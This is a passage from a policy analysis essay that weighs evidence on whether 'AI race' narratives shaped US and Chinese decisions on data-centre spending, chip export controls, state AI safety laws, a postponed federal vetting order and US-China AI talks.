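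In cloud companies' sales, ordinary demand is also hard to separate from demand driven by race beliefs. Analysts have pressed Microsoft about how much of its order backlog depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI orders computing power to reach AGI before its competitors, the contract looks like ordinary demand to Microsoft, even though a race motivated it. Published figures don't show how much demand comes from customers with this motive.

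Investors have since put pressure on companies that keep spending. Meta's shares fell about 8% after its earnings call in October 2025. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion. Executives who keep spending despite this pressure probably believe what they say about the risks of underinvesting, whether they are thinking of competitors or customers.

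### China in the campaign for data centres

The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the government and large technology companies of using fear of China to sell the AI build-out to sceptical Americans. OpenAI did appeal to fear of China when it asked the Trump administration for help with infrastructure.

Companies make a different case to the people who will live beside a data centre. In the same essay in which he warned about American leadership, Zuckerberg described the local benefits of Meta's $50 billion project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, such as $50,000 bonuses for teachers, Platformer reports. He announced a $1 billion data centre fund at the same time, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026).

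CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres on ballots in ten US states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres on nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the only place the industry won. Opponents elsewhere objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

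In most of these votes, a national story about China and whatever local benefits companies offered were not enough to persuade a majority. Voters may have accepted the race narrative anyway, since someone can want the United States to stay ahead of China and still want the data centre built in another county. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these towns may not be typical.

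A vote against one data center site may move the project elsewhere without reducing the company's total spending. If enough places refuse, though, companies will have to pay more or wait longer, whatever their executives believe about the race. Capacity shortages can already have this effect. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because of delayed deliveries from outside suppliers.

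### How strong the evidence is

No published econometric study appears to estimate how much race narratives changed AI investment. The closest is *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), which examines whether Chinese companies that talk more about AI later invest more in it. Companies that talk more tend to invest more up to four quarters later, but comparing each company with itself over time shows no increase in investment after it starts talking more. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk preceded slightly less investment.

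The study measures AI talk in general, so it can't rule out an effect of race narratives. It does show that a simple comparison of talk and spending can be misleading. A similar study of the American hyperscalers would be difficult because there are only a handful and they hear the same news at the same time. Researchers could make more progress with smaller companies, by checking whether those whose executives learn of a rival's investment plans then increase their own.

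The experiment on European firms described earlier did something close to this. It found that firms responded to news about domestic rivals but not foreign ones. That result may not apply to Meta or Google, but it is consistent with the order of events after ChatGPT and with the reasons executives gave on earnings calls.

This evidence partly supports the view that race narratives about other companies led firms to spend more and faster. It is strongest for Meta and weaker for the companies with large cloud businesses, where customer demand could have led to much the same plans. Board papers showing that directors raised a budget because of a competitor's announcement, even though their own demand forecasts didn't justify it, would make the case much stronger.

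There is only weak evidence that the narrative of a race with China raised companies' capital spending. The narrative was widespread for years before spending surged, executives rarely gave it to investors as a reason for spending, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 did not visibly change the trend.

The evidence that the race narrative increased the Pentagon's request is weak for a different reason. The request grew after prominent people warned of a race and called for more money, which is consistent with the narrative having influenced it. But the armed forces were also finding practical uses for AI, and no public record shows that officials chose a larger sum because of the narrative.

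## Export controls on AI chips

The American controls on AI chips suit process tracing better than the Pentagon's budget does, because officials who wrote them, and some who resisted them, have described how they came about. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former members of the Biden administration for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026), and warn that some of them may have exaggerated their own importance.

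### What officials announced in 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the rules covered any chip that could perform 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The second condition limited the rules to chips for data centres, where thousands of chips work together to train an AI model. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal.

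In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS said it was restricting these chips because China was using them to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to abuse human rights. One official added that China sought to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The announcement does not mention AGI or explain what would happen to the United States if China got there first.

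Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had come closer to a race narrative. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he told a technology conference that America used to aim to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership".

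Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on the National Security Council (NSC), repeated the point two weeks later. In the transcript of Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he calls the new goal "absolute advantage". He also says chipmaking machines were a good target because they are extremely hard to copy, and it makes no sense to restrict something a rival can copy overnight. BIS then used Sullivan's phrase to explain the rules at a public briefing on 13 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

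Sullivan's speech is evidence of what officials were thinking, but it can't have caused the rules, because officials had settled on the policy long before. Chivvis and Hsia report that the NSC's most senior committee approved a strategy paper in the summer of 2021 and that an initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year. The government privately told Nvidia on 26 August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China.

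### The people behind the rules

Several people who designed the controls had argued for them before they held office, so for this group the race narrative clearly came before the decision. Chhabra, Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan came from CSET, the Georgetown centre, where some of them had written reports urging Washington and its allies to limit the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire had led research at the national AI commission, which recommended such controls in 2021.

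Biden officials based the controls on the assumption that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have large effects later. Chivvis and Hsia write that these officials saw restrictions as essential for winning "the race to artificial general intelligence" and expected a few technologies, including AI, to bring outsized gains to whichever country acquired them first. This view is close to the winner-take-all version of the race narrative.

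But officials gave these recollections after ChatGPT had made an early interest in AGI look far-sighted. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says that even before ChatGPT "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". He would probably say so today whether or not he had been thinking about AGI in 2022. The older reports from CSET and the commission show that the interest in AI and computing power predates ChatGPT, but they are weaker evidence of an early interest in AGI.

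Other officials knew much the same facts but disagreed. Treasury officials, including Secretary Janet Yellen, thought China would catch up anyway. They wanted to keep it dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned the same way. Chip companies also lobbied hard against the controls, and one NSC official called the campaign by firms such as Nvidia "scorched-earth".

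Biden sided with the NSC because, according to Chivvis and Hsia, he thought the United States should not give China technology that could endanger American lives. That reason doesn't depend on believing in a race. The Wire China reports that he also told his staff to "use a scalpel", though he told them to "go for the jugular" in the wider economic contest with China. The winner-take-all version of the race narrative may therefore have influenced the people who drafted the policy more than it influenced Biden.

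Two developments explain the timing of the controls. China held huge military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited in August 2022, and one official said this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Nvidia was also about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

### The military explanation

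Much of the 2022 policy makes sense without a race to AGI. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the military bought them through shell companies. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, argues in the CSIS analysis that because of this failure and China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces, the only way left to keep chips from the military was to stop selling them to anyone in China.

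A *New York Times* article from October 2022, republished by the NZ Herald, supports him. It describes intelligence reports that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop hypersonic weapons and to try to break American codes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made a Chinese attack on Taiwan seem more likely, and the sanctions that followed showed officials how much harm chip restrictions could do.

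The methods for controlling chip exports also predate the Biden administration. During the Cold War, America and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The first Trump administration restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to American technology, and in 2020 it applied the foreign direct product rule, under which the US government claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It also pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration would probably have restricted some chips even if it had no interest in AGI.

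The military explanation accounts less well for why officials gave up the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. Chivvis and Hsia give a reason specific to AI: enough older chips would soon match the computing power of advanced ones for training models. If an old chip does a quarter of the work of a new one, a company with enough money and electricity can use four. An army that needs a few hundred chips for a targeting system will be able to get them. Denying a whole country enough chips for frontier training is a different goal, and it follows more naturally from a belief that the lead itself is what matters.

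Even this is not decisive, because designing weapons also takes large supercomputers. There is therefore partial evidence that a race narrative affected the scale of the October 2022 controls, but only weak evidence that officials would have imposed none without it. The 2021 strategy paper could settle more of this if it became public, particularly if it shows why officials rejected milder options.

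### Closing the gaps

The 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023, BIS changed the test to consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. Measuring performance against size stops a company from evading the rules by linking many small chips. The stated aim was to limit China's use of large-scale AI systems and its development of advanced weapons.

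By then, the debate inside the government had narrowed to where to set the limit on chip exports. Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the other agencies and the White House refused. Rhodium Group's *All In* summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making a high-performance chip for China.

There is little sign of a new race narrative here. Once officials had decided to keep the largest possible lead, each legal workaround gave them a reason to add another rule. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's controls also kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway.

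By late 2024, US officials feared that Chinese companies were getting chips through other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates. So in January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as an attempt to decide how widely America should share its AI technology. One former official compared the policy to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". Journalists supplied the race language. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) presented the coming limits as a way to keep an advantage in an "AI arms race". The officials' own reason was to stop smuggling and resale, which were real problems regardless of one's views on AGI.

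### Selling chips to win

The Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, after four months. Five days earlier, David Sacks, Trump's lead adviser on AI, had posted "TO WIN THE AI RACE, THE BIDEN AI DIFFUSION RULE MUST GO". This time a senior official used the race narrative openly before the decision, as an argument for selling more chips abroad. Nvidia had made a similar argument in January, saying that the rule undermined American leadership.

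Policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from exporting the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rules and good at running trained AI models. That summer it allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied the president in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

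In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the far more powerful H200. The terms followed in January 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, they are a case-by-case review, testing in the United States before export, a 25% tariff, and a limit on shipments to China of half of what Nvidia sells domestically. Sullivan objected that "we're essentially solving China's problem for it".

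Both administrations said they were trying to win, but they followed the two different ideas of winning that also divide Anthropic and Nvidia.

| | Winning means reaching AGI first | Winning means that the world runs on US technology |
|---|---|---|
| What a chip sold to China does | Speeds up a rival | Keeps a customer away from Chinese chips |
| What losing looks like | China has the most powerful AI and uses it against America | Chinese chips and models become the world's standard |
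| Policy towards China | Deny advanced chips and the machines for making them | Sell all but the best chips |
| Who argued for it | Biden's NSC staff, Anthropic | Sacks, Lutnick, Nvidia |
| What would count against it | Chinese companies reach the frontier without the chips | Chinese companies buy the chips and replace them as soon as they can |

In 2021, Yellen's Treasury argued for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology, but lost the debate. A similar argument prevailed after Trump returned to office, this time framed in terms of a race. Attributing American chip policy to "the race narrative" therefore doesn't help predict policy unless one specifies what the race is meant to win. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

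### Lobbying and rare earths

The terms of the 2025 and 2026 deals fit neither definition of the race well and look more like the result of bargaining. Selling H200s to China at all is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI, and a quota of one chip for every two sold at home could give Chinese buyers up to a third of the two countries' combined supply. A government that wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips would not make those chips 25% more expensive and limit their supply.

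China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American industry needs for magnets and electronics. In May 2025 Washington retaliated against Chinese limits on rare earths by restricting exports of chip design software, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, says that China's rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a truce over technology. CNAS (2026) likewise found that the administration had effectively paused new competitive measures against China.

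Staffing also mattered, because most of the people who had believed in maximising the lead were no longer involved in the decisions. The administration closed the NSC directorate that had designed the controls, and BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Huang could take his case straight to the president. When Trump called the H20 "obsolete", two analysts recognised Nvidia's private talking points.

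Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, calls both administrations' military case for the controls "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the Chinese army will use AI whether or not China can buy the H20, and that the contest is about ordinary commercial AI. He may be right about the H20, but his claim is harder to apply to 2022, when officials had intelligence reports about weapons.

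The American-stack story played only a modest role in the reversals. Trade bargaining explains much of their timing, and Nvidia's lobbying explains much of their direction. The story may still have made chip sales to China easier to defend. Phenomenal World notes that when the administration asked for advice on AI policy in March 2025, no major technology company publicly proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware. A few months later, officials could present such sales as a way to win the AI race. But there is only weak evidence that the story changed their decisions.

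### Rented chips and the fight in Congress

By contrast, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, which the earlier rules allowed because the chips never entered China.

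By Lutnick's definition alone, the administration should have welcomed this trade, because renters come to depend on American chips just as buyers do, and the owner can cut them off at any time. The rule makes more sense as an attempt to deny computing power, so the administration seems to have held both ideas of winning at once. Money is another possible motive, since the government collects a tariff on chips sold to China but not on chips rented out in Malaysia.

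In Congress, many members of both parties still prefer to deny China AI chips. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun. Another proposal, the MATCH Act, would push allies to align their controls with America's, according to a speaker in the US-China Business Council's *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition*.

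Here too, companies have commercial interests on both sides. The GAIN Act, an earlier proposal, would have made chipmakers satisfy American demand before selling to countries such as China. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported it. The speakers point out that American companies compete with Chinese buyers for a limited supply of chips. By restricting sales to the United States' rival in the AI race, the act would also have given these companies earlier access to chips.

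### What the controls did to Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers kept buying Nvidia chips after 2022, but they fell behind in the amount of computing they could buy. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%, which implies that sales to everyone else grew about fivefold. The chips sold to China were also weaker, so the gap in computing power probably widened more than the gap in revenue.

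People who argue that the controls failed often use DeepSeek's R1 as their main evidence. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success is therefore evidence of a gap in the first rules, but it is weak evidence about the later version that closed the gap. Phenomenal World leaves out the possibility of legal sales when it argues that either the ban worked and DeepSeek didn't need American chips, or DeepSeek got them illegally and the ban was useless.

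The people who run or watch these companies mostly describe a shortage of computing power. Sullivan says that DeepSeek's chief executive would name it as the main thing holding him back. The Cairo Review reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Both men support the controls, so they have a reason to say that the controls are having an effect. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. Its newest model would then be about six months old on average, up from three. That would be a significant handicap, but it is a forecast, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a strong reason to exaggerate the harm.

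Smuggling weakens the effect of the export controls. Phenomenal World puts the Chinese black market in AI chips at about $1 billion. If a smuggled chip costs $25,000, that would buy 40,000 chips, more than the roughly 25,000 OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. But CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that experts expect the largest training runs to need millions of chips by 2030. Smugglers would struggle to supply that many, so the controls could matter more in the future than they have so far.

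How long the shortage lasts depends on China's own chipmakers. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, which CSIS called a legitimate breakthrough because both the Trump and Biden controls had sought to prevent it. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) The manufacturer, SMIC, had already made such chips in July 2022 with machines it had bought before the rules. The rules were supposed to cut off spare parts and maintenance for those machines, The Wire China explains, but that didn't happen fast enough. But Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Sacks doubted that the shortage was so severe, a view that supported his case for selling chips to China.

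Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with unlimited chips. Critics of the controls say scarcity pushed companies such as DeepSeek to use chips more efficiently. That may be true, and the companies may keep that skill when the scarcity ends. According to the Cairo Review's essay, the costs to chip companies outside China also total hundreds of billions of dollars. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat while giving China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Which effect is larger will depend on how soon AI becomes decisive, if it does, which is part of the disagreement over what winning means.

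### Self-reliance as the answer

Chinese officials called the 2022 rules an effort to sabotage their country's development. Lamb's (2022) commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN blamed an American "Cold War mentality". Such responses produced a counter-narrative in which America tries to hold China down and China becomes strong by relying on itself. State media effusively praised Huawei for its 2023 phone and, two years later, praised DeepSeek's R1 in similar terms.

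China's drive for self-reliance in chips began before the US export controls of October 2022, though those rules gave its supporters better evidence for their case. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive moment for China's leaders to April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers. This earlier start helps explain why Beijing's first response to the October 2022 rules seemed so mild. Its plans were already under way, and Chinese companies had been stockpiling chipmaking machines because they expected tighter controls.

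The counter-narrative may have changed a decision in 2025. Chinese officials were furious at Lutnick's word "addicted", which recalled the opium that foreign powers once forced China to import. They told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned all purchases of Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. Chinese laboratories were short of computing power at the time.

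Beijing had other reasons for the ban. It guarantees customers for Huawei's chips, and refusing a concession can be a way to bargain for a better one. Still, the instruction came soon after the insult and hurt the companies China most wants to succeed, which suggests that the insult influenced the decision. The evidence that a narrative changed a decision about chips is about as strong here as in any American case.

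## Safety laws and talks with China

People use the race narrative to justify restrictions on a rival in disputes over chips, but also to argue against AI safety laws that would restrict American companies. They argue that safety tests, reports and approvals slow developers down, and that China will not burden its own companies in the same way, so every American rule shrinks the country's lead. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

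### Deregulating to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who accept it think that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any risk that oversight could remove, so a country should win first and tidy up later. Abiri doesn't argue about whether "race" is the right word. He asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country safer, and answers that it would do so only if three assumptions all hold:

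1. A burst of speed now produces a durable lead that rivals can't quickly close.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter. (Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing, because its supporters think the drag is high.)
3. Reaching the frontier first protects a country more than hurried, lightly checked AI endangers it.

Abiri disputes the idea that the American lead is durable, citing Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The best American model was rated 9.3% above the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% above it in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret because the ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, but the gap clearly narrowed, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

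A short lead helps both sides of this argument. If America is only about three months ahead, a rule that delays every release by three months could erase that lead. Abiri has to reply that a three-month lead isn't worth much. That is plausible for office software but much less so if an intelligence explosion is close, so the dispute over regulation depends partly on the dispute over how powerful AI will become.

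Abiri's evidence that good rules needn't slow anyone down is mixed. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test products under supervision, and it cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both cases show that a well-run approval process is faster than a badly run one, but neither compares approval with no approval. A ten-month review would be longer than any recent estimate of America's lead. Abiri also offers a survey of investors as early evidence about AI rules, but their answers were about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

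Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do damage. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. A law that requires every AI developer to hire compliance staff could similarly hurt start-ups while barely affecting Google.

Chinese developers do face rules. Since 2023 they have had to file their algorithms with the government and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Abiri cites a report that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie for about six months. When David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025, he said China would "obviously not" restrain its companies as the order had restrained American ones. China already had stricter checks before release, although officials wrote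 them largely to control political content. They also softened the draft rules to help the industry, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

The third assumption is the hardest to judge. Abiri argues that unchecked models give everyone, including a country's enemies, help with cyberattacks now and biological weapons later, and eventually lead to AI that nobody controls. The best reply is that American rules bind only American developers. If a Chinese company releases a model that can break into banks, American banks will need a better one to find their security flaws first. This is a good reason to develop strong models quickly, but a weaker reason to sell them to the public before anyone has tested them.

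### The veto in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The AI Now Institute found that companies used the race with China as an argument against the bill. Opponents also said it would hurt start-ups and drive engineers out of the state.

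Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He didn't mention China. He used the word "race" to describe the hurry to regulate AI, so a keyword count would probably have misclassified the message.

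The evidence that the race narrative influenced the governor is weak. The timing fits, since he had surely heard the narrative by then. But he gave other reasons, and with 32 leading AI companies in his state, he could worry about driving them out even without a story about China.

### The repeal and the Action Plan

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In the order, the White House also called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, his staff said its "onerous" requirements would have threatened American technological leadership.

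Although that sounds like the race narrative, the repeal is also weak evidence of the narrative's influence, because partisan politics would have produced the same decision on the same date. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's AI order in their July 2024 platform, where they complained that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They did not mention China in that passage. Trump also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, many of them unrelated to technology.

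Company influence on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is harder to judge. Companies supplied a lot of race language while officials were writing the plan. OpenAI, for example, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in January, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* shows Google quoting that aim back to the government in March. The companies can't have given the plan that aim, but they may have influenced its details. Google and OpenAI both asked for federal rules to override state ones. Under the plan, federal agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds.

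The plan also recommended that the government test advanced models for national security risks. Officials therefore used the race to argue for both fewer rules and more testing in the same document. The conclusions they drew from the race seem to have depended on what they already thought about regulation.

### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the race to China. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Many senators who voted to remove it had said that America must beat China, which suggests that accepting the race narrative doesn't commit a politician to any particular policy based on it. Senators also had to consider governors and voters who wanted state laws on child safety and deepfakes.

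Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that threatened states whose AI laws his administration disliked. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would set federal rules and temporarily suspend certain state laws. The draft is a considerable retreat from the earlier proposal, which would have banned state AI laws for ten years without setting federal rules.

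### The order Trump postponed

The clearest case is an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. Its drafters were responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had limited its release. Most of the draft directed federal agencies to protect their own computers. It also invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and trusted companies could fix weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out any licensing scheme.

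The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

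In this case there is some evidence of what Trump heard beforehand. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called him that morning. The law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that Sacks argued a voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime, slow American developers and give China the lead. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

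Officials and industry sources gave reporters several other explanations. The text of the revised order, which Trump signed on 2 June, helps to evaluate those explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Several chief executives couldn't attend | The same text at a later date | The text changed |
| Trump "just hates regulation" | No order, or a long delay | He signed 12 days later |
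| The Treasury had too large a role | A smaller role for the Treasury | The Treasury still leads the work on software flaws |
| A long review would cost America its lead | A shorter review | The limit fell from 90 days to 30 |
| Some companies wanted to avoid a long review | A shorter review | The limit fell from 90 days to 30 |

The last two explanations predict the same thing, and no public document helps to tell them apart. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg may have believed what they said about China, but Musk and Zuckerberg also run companies that would have had to wait. Commercial interest didn't lead every company to the same view. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary vetting. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the review but accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback. It would have been as long as the whole gap Raschka measured between the best open-weight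 Chinese model and the best American ones. But a company could have kept developing its next model during the wait, or refused to take part.

This is partial evidence that the race narrative delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review to a third of its original length. The evidence is stronger than in the earlier cases because the argument reached the president before he decided, and the change in the text matches the argument. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the phrase "global AI dominance" but no mention of China.

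Trump treated the lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner had valued it as a chance to do so safely.

### The laws that passed anyway

Three large states passed AI safety laws during this period. Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order threatening the states. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

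| Measure | What it asks of developers | Limits on release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, outside audits, a way to shut the model down | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Draft federal order | Voluntary early access for the government | A wait of up to 90 days | Postponed in May 2026 |
| Signed federal order | Voluntary early access for the government | A wait of up to 30 days | Signed in June 2026 |
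| SB 53, California | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No fixed wait | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No fixed wait | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No fixed wait | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

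The details of New York's law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of Illinois's audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California provides the best comparison because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, in 2025. Talk of a race with China was louder in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, so if fear of China had decided the veto, Newsom should have been more reluctant to sign the second bill. The main change was in the bill itself. SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing risky models and relied on developers publishing safety information instead, following the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto.

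None of the three state laws makes a company wait. The race narrative is about losing time, so an opponent who uses it against a law has to show that the law delays companies. That is easy for a 90-day review but difficult for a duty to publish a document that most frontier companies already publish. RAISE and SB 53 also put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the Dodd-Frank objection about small firms mostly does not apply to them.

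Companies also became more open to state regulation. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only cautious approval, but it endorsed SB 53. By May 2026 OpenAI was seeking state regulation, and Semafor reports that the White House had approved. Large developers may prefer a few similar state laws to a dozen different ones, or to a stricter federal law after an accident. When the companies that usually warn about China support a bill, or stop opposing it, legislators hear the warning less often.

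State legislators may also be less open to the race argument. They are not responsible for competing with China, and Schiff and Schiff found that stories about that competition interested them no more than stories about ethics did.

The race narrative may still have influenced what the laws contain. Hochul negotiated changes to New York's bill that brought it closer to California's less strict one. But the companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want those changes, so they are weak evidence of the narrative's influence. The pattern about waiting times is also only suggestive, because there are only six measures to compare.

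### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Plans for AI talks under Trump began at his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry said that the two leaders had agreed on an AI dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later Trump postponed the American AI safety order to avoid losing ground to China.

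Xi visited Washington in late September. The two governments' accounts of the visit agree on the main points but differ in tone. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. This will complicate studies that count words, because American government documents now use a term closely tied to the winner-take-all version of the race narrative for ordinary chatbots.

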